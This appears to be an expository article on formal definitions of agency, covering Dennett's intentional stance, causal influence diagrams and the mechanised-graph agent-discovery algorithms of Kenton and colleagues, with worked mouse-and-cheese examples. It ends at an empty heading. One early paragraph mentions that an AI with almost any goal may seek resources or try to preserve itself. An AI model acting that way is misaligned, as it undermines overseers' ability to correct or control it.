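# Defining agents by how they adapt when their environment changes

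## Background: goals, policies and causal models

In artificial intelligence and much of philosophy, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of some outcome. Many things produce outcomes without pursuing them, and the difference is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that enters into a causal relationship acts on something else, so agents would be virtually everywhere. The usual, much narrower sense covers only intentional action.

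In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so its size is optimal for stopping the water, much as the firm's price is optimal for profit. But the firm would probably change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were widened.

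The question matters for AI because a trained neural network may face situations unlike its training. A network with goals of its own may find new ways to achieve them in those situations, while a network without goals would only repeat responses that used to work. Kenton and colleagues warn that goal-directed behaviour can become pathological outside the conditions designers anticipated, and that a system with almost any goal may seek resources or try to preserve itself in order to achieve that goal.

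### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work starts from an idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One way is to trace its physical state forward using the laws of nature (the physical stance), which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. Another is to learn the program and assume that the machine runs it correctly (the design stance), but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining way is to work out which move would be best, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the machine to make it (the intentional stance).

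Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. People do this with animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right, anyone can predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about its brain or its earlier training.

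One objection is that the procedure works on everything. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett rules the lectern out because ascribing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

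It is less clear that a thermostat has beliefs. Saying that it believes the room is too cold helps a householder predict when the boiler will come on, but an engineer can predict this without mentioning beliefs. The same control mechanism could also regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to them, so there is little reason to say that its internal states are about heat. Dennett then imagines giving the device more senses and more ways to act. As it gains them, there are fewer other systems it could be connected to and still work. If its environment changes, however, it will respond by moving into a new internal state that works there. Later definitions of agency emphasize this ability to adapt.

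If an engineer can do without attributing beliefs to a thermostat, a clever enough observer might be able to do without attributing them to us. Robert Nozick raised this objection with the example of Martian physicists who predict human behaviour particle by particle. Dennett replies that observers are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Martians who foresaw every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors would still miss the fact that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

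The formal literature also takes from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent as picking an action because it "expects" the action to lead to an outcome that it finds desirable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a formal definition of intention on the same idea, so that the intention with which an agent acts depends on its reasons for choosing as it does. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) gives the everyday example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green and probably would not bother if the grass needed no water.

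The general fact that watering makes grass green influences Mr Jones's decision this morning. That fact was already true, and he had the chance to learn it. This evening's green grass does not influence the decision, so causation does not run backwards, although saying that the consequence drives the behaviour can make it sound that way. To state this precisely, we need a language that separates an event from the rule governing it and can express what would happen if the rule were different.

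### Causal models, seeing and doing

Causal models provide that language. The running example here comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A mouse stands on the middle square of a row of three. Some cheese lies on the left or the right square, each with probability one half. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then goes left or right. $S$ is the position of the cheese, $D$ is the mouse's movement, and $T$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

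A causal graph for this situation has one node per variable and an arrow for each direct influence. The arrows are $S \to D$, because the mouse reacts to what it sees, and $S \to T$ and $D \to T$, because getting the cheese depends on both positions. An arrow from one variable to another means that, for some setting of the remaining variables, intervening to change the first would change the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows. For example, leaving out an arrow from $D$ to $S$ assumes that the mouse's movement has no effect on where the cheese is.

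The graph gives only the structure. To get numbers, the modeller attaches to each variable a probability distribution that depends on its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it. Suppose the mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time and the wrong way otherwise. The probability of any complete course of events is then a product of one factor per variable:

$$P(S, D, T) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(T \mid S, D)$$

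A structural causal model goes further by moving all the chance into background variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses Pearl's definition, in which each variable in the graph is a deterministic function of its parents and its own background variable, and the background variables are independent of one another. In the mouse example, a coin toss can determine where the cheese is, and a ten-sided die can determine whether the mouse errs. The mouse goes to the cheese on a roll of 1 to 8 and the other way on a 9 or 10. $T$ needs no chance, since it equals 1 exactly when $D$ and $S$ match. With such a model, we can work out what would have happened in a particular run if something had been different. If the coin put the cheese on the right, the die came up 3, and the mouse ate, then with the cheese on the left and the same roll, the mouse would have gone left and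 still eaten.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Formally, it replaces that variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" into the variable. For example, $do(D = \text{right})$ means that someone picks the mouse up and puts it on the right-hand square, whatever it saw. A soft intervention replaces the variable's function with a different function instead of a constant. An example is training the mouse to head for the cheese 95% of the time.

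Intervening on a variable and observing it can give quite different answers. These are the probabilities of the four possible combinations when nobody interferes:

| | Mouse goes left | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cheese on the right | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose an observer sees the mouse go right, and nothing else. The right-hand column adds up to 0.5, of which 0.4 has the cheese on the right, so

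$$P(T = 1 \mid D = \text{right}) = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8$$

Now suppose the observer puts the mouse on the right. The factor $P(D \mid S)$ drops out of the product, because the mouse's reaction no longer determines where it goes, and the other factors stay as they were:

$$P(T = 1 \mid do(D = \text{right})) = P(S = \text{right}) \times 1 + P(S = \text{left}) \times 0 = 0.5$$

If a mouse goes right of its own accord, that is good evidence that the cheese is on the right, but if someone pushed it right, its movement is no evidence of where the cheese is.

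We could not have worked this out from the table alone. Suppose the mouse moves at random, without seeing anything, and a trainer then drops the cheese on the mouse's side 80% of the time. The four probabilities are the same, but the arrow now runs from $D$ to $S$, and pushing the mouse to the right gives it the cheese with probability 0.8. Similarly, Pearl points out that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain why in an introduction to causal models of agents. The same distribution factorises in more than one way, and without the graph we cannot tell which factor the intervention should replace.

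### Decisions, policies and expected utility

A causal influence diagram treats the mouse's movement as a choice, whereas so far we have treated it like any other event. The diagram is a causal graph in which each variable is a decision, a utility or, if it is neither, a chance variable. By convention, decisions are drawn as squares, utilities as diamonds and chance variables as circles. In the mouse's diagram, $S$ is a chance variable and $D$ is a decision. $T$ can serve directly as the utility, a numerical score for what the mouse is supposedly after. Unlike other arrows, those into a decision show what information is available when the decision is made.

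A decision also differs from a chance variable in how it gets its function. Everitt and colleagues specify a function for every variable except the decision, which has none until someone chooses a policy. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, possibly with some randomness. Once a policy is chosen, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and interventions work as before.

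We can compare policies by their expected utility, which is the average score a policy would obtain, weighting each outcome by its probability under that policy. If there are several utility variables, we add their scores. The sighted mouse has four policies that use no randomness. Always going towards the cheese has an expected utility of 1, always going away from it has 0, and always going left and always going right have 0.5 each. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility available. Blindfolding the mouse removes the arrow $S \to D$ and lowers the highest expected utility it can obtain from 1 to 0.5.

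The difference between seeing and doing also matters when someone weighs up single actions this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has an undetectable potassium deficiency on some days, which tends both to make her eat bananas and to give her migraines. Eating a banana adds one unit to her utility and a migraine subtracts 20. If she treats eating a banana as evidence of the deficiency, her expected utility is about −12 if she eats one and −2.4 if she doesn't, so she should abstain. But the banana doesn't cause migraines. If she treats her choice as an intervention, her expected utility is −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat it. Philosophers still argue about which calculation a rational person should use, though the two agree if Cheryl already knows that she is intervening. The interventional calculation is the natural choice for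 an account of agency, since pursuing an outcome means trying to bring it about.

Kenton and colleagues use a slightly different mouse example. The mouse cannot see the cheese, and it stands on ice. With probability 0.75, it ends up on the side it chose; otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's decision $D$ affects its position $X$, which affects its utility $U$, again 1 for cheese and 0 for none. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese were instead on the left with probability 0.9, these probabilities would swap and going left would be optimal.

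All of this assumes that $D$ should be a square. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, remark in a footnote that a causal graph can represent Dennett's physical stance and an influence diagram the intentional stance. Redrawing a circle as a square is therefore the formal counterpart of deciding to treat something as an agent, and nothing in the mathematics prevents this when it is silly. As with the lectern, one could treat the rock as an agent by making its size a decision and a dry pipe its utility, and it would then have an optimal policy. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume a diagram without much justification, and that the resulting mistakes can carry over into safety analyses.

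### Two families of account

Two kinds of account try to say when it is justified to draw a variable as a square, meaning a decision. The first is based on adaptation. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They make this precise by adding mechanism variables, which represent the rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is. The second is based on predictability. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises some utility function. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a degree rather than the yes or no of the adaptation test. Both accounts have roots in Dennett, but they can disagree. Suppose a mouse always walks towards the cheese it sees, out of a habit that no experience can alter. Assuming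 that it wants cheese, one can predict its every move. But if someone rigged the floor so that each step carried it the opposite way, it would keep walking towards the cheese and missing it, so by the adaptation test it is not an agent.

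## Agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change

The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues depends on how a system would respond if its actions had different effects, even if those effects never change. Their examples of the firm and the rock show why actual behaviour is not enough to identify an agent. The firm's price and the rock's size are equally optimal, so someone who watched them for a year under constant conditions could not tell from the results which was the agent. Only a change in the customers or the pipe would reveal the difference.

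Even the firm adapts to a change only if it finds out about it. If customers' tastes shift overnight and no sales figures have come in yet, the firm still charges yesterday's price, and for that day it behaves just like the rock. A fair test therefore has to change how the world responds to the system's actions, then give the system a chance to detect the change before checking its policy. We can't conclude much from an unchanged policy unless we know the system had that chance.

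### Events and the rules behind them

To state the test formally, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables to the causal graph. In a mechanised structural causal model, every variable for an event has a partner that represents the rule behind the event. The events are the object-level variables. Their partners are the mechanism variables, written with a tilde, and each one fixes how its event depends on that event's object-level parents. For the mouse on the ice, the pairs are:

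| Object-level variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| $D$, the side the mouse chooses | $\tilde D$, the mouse's policy |
| $X$, the side where it ends up | $\tilde X$, the probability $p$ that it ends up on the side it chose |
| $U$, whether it gets the cheese | $\tilde U$, the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right |

Here $q$ is the probability that a mouse on the right-hand square gets fed. It belongs with $U$ because this graph has no separate variable for the position of the cheese.

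The graph of such a model is called a mechanised causal graph and has three kinds of arrow. The arrows $D \to X$ and $X \to U$ connect events, as in any causal graph. Each mechanism also has an arrow to its own event, such as $\tilde X \to X$. The remaining arrows connect mechanisms, and this example has two, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. The arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ means that the mouse's policy can change when the ice becomes more or less slippery, even if the cheese probability stays the same.

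Many causal methods in machine learning assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. This follows from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which states that changing one mechanism leaves all the others unchanged. In the standard example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the same physical law links altitude to temperature in all of them. The principle fails for the mouse, whose policy changes when the ice does. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to such a rule, so methods that rely on it may give wrong results on data about people or about AI systems during training.

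Mechanisms can influence each other in a loop, even though events cannot. For example, if two shops on the same street each consider the other when setting prices, each shop's pricing rule influences the other's.

### Changes that leave time to adapt

An object-level intervention changes one event without changing any rule. For example, someone who picks up the mouse once and puts it on the left-hand square intervenes on $X$. A mechanism intervention changes a rule, as when someone intervenes on $\tilde X$ by scattering sand on the ice and leaving it there.

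Kenton and colleagues make this concrete by supposing that the mouse goes through the same situation many times and can learn only from earlier runs. A mechanism intervention applies in every run, so the mouse has time to learn about it. To measure $\tilde D$, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and then records many runs (strictly, infinitely many). An object-level intervention affects a single run after that point, when it is too late for the mouse to adjust.

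Repetition also explains why $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ does not run backwards in time, although it leads from the rule for an outcome to the rule for an earlier choice. Kenton and colleagues derive an arrow of this kind for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs, as a gambler might pick among slot machines. In round 1 it picks $X^1$ and receives $U^1$, which depends on the payoff rule $\tilde U^1$. Its policy for round 2, $\tilde X^2$, depends on what it picked and received in round 1. The influence therefore runs forwards:

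$$\tilde U^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde X^2$$

Dropping the events of round 1 from the graph shortens this to $\tilde U^1 \to \tilde X^2$. The last step merges the two rounds' copies of each mechanism. Observing a merged mechanism means observing it in round 2, and intervening on it means setting it in both rounds. The result is a single arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde X$, from the payoff rule to the policy.

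Whether a system has the chance to adapt can make a large difference. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) analyse a game in which a worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm wants to hire hard workers but sees only whether the worker has a degree. The worker gains 5 units of utility from a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. In one equilibrium, both types of worker go to university and the firm hires only graduates, so the worker's expected utility is 3.5.

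Now suppose a fair lottery replaces the worker's choice, so that half of all workers get a university place. If nobody tells the firm, it continues to hire only graduates, and the worker's expected utility falls to $0.5 \times 3.5 = 1.75$. If the firm knows about the lottery in advance, its best policy is to hire everyone, since a worker picked at random is still worth hiring and a degree no longer indicates who works hard. The worker's expected utility then rises to 4.25.

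Hammond and colleagues call a secret change a post-policy intervention and an announced change a pre-policy intervention, and they invented mechanised graphs to represent both in one model. They assume the modeller already knows who the players are and what each wants. Arrows between mechanisms run only into decision rules, and for each decision the modeller supplies an assumption about how the player chooses a rule, such as always playing a best response or accepting one that is nearly as good. These assumptions let the modeller work out which mechanisms each player would respond to. They leave the discovery of games from data to future work.

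Kenton and colleagues remove the labels for decisions and utilities and allow arrows between any two mechanisms. They also reason in the opposite direction, inferring which players must be present from the responses an experimenter observes. They make the simplifying assumption that the model always has a single solution, whereas Hammond and colleagues allow for several equilibria in a game and answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium.

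Both approaches require someone to sort the variables into events and mechanisms beforehand. Ryan Carey, one of Hammond's co-authors, objected in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work that physical systems do not come already sorted, and that there may be no objectively right answer about what counts as an animal's policy. On Carey's reading, the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Tom Everitt, an author of both papers, replied that repetition provides a natural division, as in the bandit example, where the mechanisms can be derived from the events of a repeated game alone.

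This reply works well for a mouse that learns slowly over many runs, but less well for people. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, pointed out that an agent that can reflect may change its policy after a single event. For example, a commuter who hears one announcement that a line has closed will take another route at once. A modeller can count the announcement as part of the mechanism intervention, but has to make that judgement case by case, before running any experiment.

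### The mouse in numbers

The earlier calculation of the mouse's chances, with $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, extends to any values of the two parameters:

$$P(U = 1 \mid do(D = \text{right})) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Going left gets the cheese with the remaining probability. The rightmost expression shows that going right is better exactly when $p$ and $q$ are both above or both below one half.

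| $p$ | $q$ | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

When $p$ is 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it did not choose. This happens in the last row, where the cheese is probably on the left, so the mouse should set off to the right to end up on the left. A mouse that always set off towards the side more likely to have the cheese would get this row wrong. To get all four rows right, the mouse's policy has to respond to the effects of its movements as well as to where the cheese tends to be.

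A small change to the environment may not show whether a system adapts. If an experimenter lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves $p$ at 0.75, going right still gets the cheese with probability 0.55, so even a perfectly rational mouse will keep going right.

### Terminal edges

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it responds to the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues use structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. The intervention has to be on the mechanism because the system needs the chance to learn that the variable has been disconnected.

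In the mouse's world, setting $p$ to 0.5 disconnects $X$ from $D$, because the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses. Setting $q$ to 0.5 disconnects $U$ from $X$, because the cheese is equally likely to be in either square.

An arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ between mechanisms is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- After $W$ loses its effects on its children, $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$. We can call this the outcome cut. It shows that $W$ matters for its own sake and not for what it leads to.
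- After $V$ loses its effects on its children, $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$. We can call this the action cut. It shows that $V$ was responding because of what it could bring about.

(One sentence in the paper words the action cut the wrong way round, as Leventov noticed, but the formal definition matches the version here.)

The arrow from the cheese to the policy, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, is terminal because it meets both conditions. The outcome cut changes nothing because $U$ has no children, so moving $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 still makes the mouse switch from right to left. With $p$ set to 0.5 for the action cut, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 for both choices whatever $q$ is, so the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese.

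The arrow from the ice to the policy, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$, disappears under the outcome cut. When $q$ is 0.5, the mouse gets the cheese half the time whatever $p$ is. It therefore stops responding to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

The action cut is meant to exclude responses that have nothing to do with pursuing an outcome. Suppose widening the pipe makes the water run faster, and faster water wears the rock down. The rock's size then responds to a change in how water flows past it. But the rock would wear down in the same way even if its size had no effect on the flow. The response therefore remains after the action cut, so the arrow is not terminal.

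### Algorithm 1: finding the graph by intervening

Kenton and colleagues turn these definitions into a procedure. It takes the probability distributions that result from intervening on the variables in every possible way and produces a mechanised causal graph with the terminal edges marked.

1. Choose two variables, $W$ and $V$, and hold all the others fixed by intervention. Change $W$ and see whether the distribution of $V$ changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$. Do this for every ordered pair of variables, object-level and mechanism alike.
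2. Sort the arrows into the three kinds. If an event has no mechanism or more than one, or if an arrow runs from an event to a mechanism, stop and report an error, because the variables do not form a mechanised model.
3. Apply the outcome cut to each arrow between mechanisms. Disconnect the children of $W$ from their causes, hold the other mechanisms fixed and vary $\tilde W$. If $\tilde V$ changes, mark the arrow as terminal.
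4. Apply the action cut to each arrow between mechanisms. Disconnect the children of $V$ from their causes and vary $\tilde W$ again. If $\tilde V$ still changes, remove any mark.

The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. In one pair, $D$ is the mouse's choice and $U$ is whether it eats. The choice affects whether the mouse eats, but when the experimenter holds the mouse's position fixed, changing $D$ has no effect on $U$. The procedure therefore draws no arrow from $D$ to $U$.

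Holding everything else fixed is just as important for mechanisms. In the hiring game, if bad hires became more costly, the firm might change its hiring policy, and workers might then change their minds about university. But a worker who knows the hiring policy has no use for information about the firm's costs, so if the policy is held fixed, the worker doesn't respond, and there is no direct arrow from the firm's payoff to the worker's decision rule.

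The procedure always returns the correct graph if the data come from a mechanised model and the experimenter can disconnect every variable from its causes, since each step checks the relevant definition. It can require many tests, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables and each pair may need testing under many settings of the rest. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods of causal discovery exist but usually require further assumptions. In the discussion with Leventov, Everitt gave less weight to practicality and valued the experiments mainly because someone could run them in principle, which gives a definite meaning to the claim that something is an agent.

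### Algorithm 2: labelling decisions, utilities and agents

The next step uses only the graph and requires no more experiments. For every terminal edge $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, it labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. All other object-level variables are chance variables. Variables belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through other mechanisms, regardless of the edges' direction. Removing the mechanisms then leaves an influence diagram, which Kenton and colleagues call a game graph because it may contain several agents.

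The mouse's graph has only one terminal edge, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, so the mouse's choice becomes a decision, the cheese a utility, and the mouse's position a chance variable. A modeller would have drawn the same diagram by intuition, but here the squares and diamonds come from experimental results.

Suppose we add another variable, $F$, for the footprints that the mouse leaves in the frost, with an arrow $D \to F$. The mouse's choice affects where the footprints are. But if the frost hardened so that the mouse left no prints, the mouse would still go the same way, so there is no arrow from $\tilde F$ to $\tilde D$, and $F$ is a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues suggest using adaptation in this way to separate the effects a system is trying to have from incidental ones.

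The hiring game has two terminal edges, one from the worker's payoff to the worker's decision rule and one from the firm's payoff to the firm's decision rule. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so the procedure finds two agents, even though each one's decisions affect both payoffs. A chain of physical events $X \to Y \to Z$ has no arrows between mechanisms, so the procedure finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

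Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for converting a game graph back to a mechanised graph. The mechanised graph can contain more information, however, because the mechanism of a chance variable may depend on other mechanisms, which a game graph cannot show. The conversion therefore works only under extra conditions.

### When the labels are sure to be right

The main theorem, Theorem 1, starts from a system that really is a game, with certain decisions, utilities and agents. If it satisfies five assumptions, then running Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 produces exactly the right game graph:

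$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{G}_{\text{real}}$$

In plain words, the assumptions are as follows.

1. If we join each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, leaving out any that it affects only through another of that agent's utilities, then every connected group contains at least one decision and one utility, and it comprises all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent. This rules out, for example, a person and a robot that share a utility.
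2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent adopts a policy that maximises its expected utility in every situation, given the policies of the others. This includes being able to find out about the intervention.
3. Agents break ties consistently. Each has a fixed order of preference among policies and picks the first of those that are equally good.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms.
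5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The mouse example illustrates the proof. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can set $p$ and $q$ to 1, so that the mouse always reaches the side it chooses and the cheese is always on the right. An optimal mouse then goes right, but it goes left if the experimenter changes $q$ to 0. This establishes the arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, which passes the outcome cut. When the experimenter disconnects the mouse's position from its choice, all policies become equally good, and consistent tie-breaking means that the mouse keeps the same policy wherever the cheese is. The arrow therefore also passes the action cut. Without consistent tie-breaking, a mouse might change its policy with $q$ even though its choice no longer mattered, and the procedure would fail to identify that choice as a decision.

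The same construction works for longer paths from a decision to a utility, with each variable copying the one before it. The proof must also show that the procedure adds no false labels. If $W$ is not a utility and no longer affects its children, then changing its mechanism cannot affect anyone's expected utility, so no agent responds and $W$ is not labelled a utility. For variables that are not decisions, the proof relies directly on the fourth assumption.

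Because of that appeal, the theorem shows only that if decisions leave this particular trace and nothing else does, the experiments will find all the decisions and sort them correctly. It does not show that only agents adapt in this way, because the fourth assumption already rules out terminal edges into anything but a decision. Someone who doubts that adaptation is what makes a system an agent has to be persuaded by cases such as the firm and the rock, to which the theorem adds nothing. The journal version of the work also makes its claim conditional. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describe an algorithm for discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification that the 2022 abstract lacked.

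Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive, since it excludes cases that a modeller might well care about, and they call the others more benign. But no real mouse chooses optimally after every possible change to its world, so the second assumption is demanding as well. Fortunately, finding a decision takes much less than the full theorem does. Algorithm 2 will identify a decision under four weaker conditions:

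- The model includes the utility that the decision serves, or at least some variable on the path from the decision to that utility.
- This variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour.
- The experimenter can make a change that alters which policy is best.
- The agent has a way of responding to that change.

A clumsy mouse that picks the better side only 80% of the time still adapts, because it usually goes right when $q$ is 0.9 and left when $q$ is 0.1. Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to only 0.6 would not change its policy, because going right would still be best. Whether a system adapts can also depend on where we draw its boundary. An installed thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but a system that includes the thermostat's designers can, because they would have built it differently had they known.

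Under the weaker conditions, however, the procedure may also label variables as decisions when no agent controls them. An experimenter who can be sure only that these conditions hold may find every decision in the system without knowing which labels are correct.

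## Reaching the same end by different means, stated formally

The adaptation test detects changes of policy, but people often recognise a goal by what stays the same while the policy changes. A driver who finds the usual road closed takes another one and still gets home. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, calls this equifinality, meaning that a system can reach the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways. For example, a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, half of a divided egg or two fused eggs. The biologist Driesch concluded from such experiments that a soul-like factor must guide the embryo with the finished animal in view.

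Von Bertalanffy showed that equifinality needs no such factor, because it arises in simple systems that exchange material with their surroundings. Suppose a substance flows into a tank at a constant rate $E$, and the tank loses it at a rate proportional to the amount $Q$ already there. Then

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = E - kQ, \qquad Q(t) = \frac{E}{k} - \left(\frac{E}{k} - Q_0\right)e^{-kt}$$

where $Q_0$ is the starting amount. The term containing $Q_0$ shrinks to nothing, so the tank always settles at $E/k$. With an inflow of 10 grams per minute and $k = 0.1$, it settles at 100 grams whether it starts empty or with 300 grams.

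Von Bertalanffy's formal definition covers less than the informal one. It requires the final state to stay the same when the initial conditions change, but holds the constants fixed. If a wider drain doubles $k$ to 0.2, the tank settles at 50 grams. It would return to 100 only if someone doubled the inflow, because nothing in the tank adjusts the inflow.

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, offers another model of goal-seeking, based on feedback. A sensor measures how far the system is from its target, and the system acts to reduce the difference. When a person reaches for a pencil, for example, the nervous system receives reports of how far the hand still has to go. The cybernetician Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could also change how it responded. When one of its variables passed a critical value, the machine switched to a new set of rules,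 and it continued switching until one kept its variables within bounds. Von Bertalanffy describes this as adaptation by trial and error.

### Correction, adaptation and success

These examples combine three properties that the formal accounts treat differently:

- Correction: a single policy produces different actions in different situations, and these lead to the same end. For the mouse that sees the cheese, the arrow $S \to D$ between two events represents this.
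- Adaptation: the policy itself changes when a mechanism changes, which an arrow between mechanisms represents.
- Lasting success: the system still does well after a mechanism changes. No arrow represents this, because it depends on how much utility the policy obtains.

A system can have one of these without the others. The mouse whose habit of walking towards cheese can't change corrects for where the cheese is, but it neither adapts nor succeeds when someone reverses the floor. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees even after someone strips out the insulation and the room loses heat faster, so it succeeds under the new mechanism without changing its policy.

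Kenton and colleagues' definition requires only that an agent would change its policy, not that the new policy would be any good. They list the cybernetic view as one on which behaviour adapts "to achieve an objective", which suggests success as well as adaptation. Four mice on the ice illustrate the difference. As before, $p$ is the chance that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and $q$ is the chance that the cheese is on the right. Each cell gives the mouse's choice and its chance of getting the cheese.

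| Mouse | $p=0.75$, $q=0.9$ | $p=0.75$, $q=0.1$ | $p=0.25$, $q=0.9$ | $p=0.25$, $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better side | Right, 0.70 | Left, 0.70 | Left, 0.70 | Right, 0.70 |
| Always goes right | Right, 0.70 | Right, 0.30 | Right, 0.30 | Right, 0.70 |
| Heads for the likelier side, ignoring the ice | Right, 0.70 | Left, 0.70 | Right, 0.30 | Left, 0.30 |
| Picks the worse side | Left, 0.30 | Right, 0.30 | Right, 0.30 | Left, 0.30 |

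Only the first mouse reaches the same end by different means, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. It goes right in two of the worlds and left in the other two, and its chance of eating is 0.70 in all four.

The last mouse adapts just as readily and always does badly. It has the same mechanised graph as the first mouse, because both respond to the same changes and stop responding under the same cuts. The procedure therefore labels its movement a decision and the cheese a utility, as it does for the first mouse. The labels show that the cheese matters to the mouse's choice, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

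The mouse that ignores the ice adapts to changes in $q$, but it fails the action cut. It keeps following the likelier side even when the ice makes its movements useless, so the arrow from the cheese to its policy is not terminal. The terminal-edge test is therefore stricter than the one-sentence definition, though it still does not require success.

Success comes in only through the main theorem's separate assumption that every agent plays a best response, meaning an optimal policy. For a mouse that wants cheese, this excludes the last three rows of the table. Its chance of eating is then always

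$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|\left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A best response guarantees only that no other policy would have done better, not that the agent reaches the same end. In the earlier example where $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the best choice stays the same but the mouse eats less often. A weaker assumption would limit regret, the gap between the utility a policy obtains and the best obtainable.

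Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, separate success from adaptation in their definitions. They choose a standard of rationality, usually best response, and a utility function. Relative to that choice, a policy belongs to an agent if it meets the standard under every setting of the other mechanisms. This condition alone is too easy to satisfy, because if the utility function gives every outcome the same score, every policy is a best response and a rock counts as an agent. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings.

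Here, utility is a function of the variables in the graph rather than a variable itself. For example, two agents can both care about the number of bicycles in the world, with one wanting more and the other fewer. This also distinguishes the cheese-seeking mouse from the cheese-avoiding one, since each plays a best response to a different function of the same variable.

The extra condition still allows some empty cases. The rock that faster water wears down has different sizes in different settings, and any size is a best response to a constant utility, so the rock counts as a non-trivial agent for that utility. Kenton and colleagues exclude the rock with the action cut.

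### A fixed end in the graph

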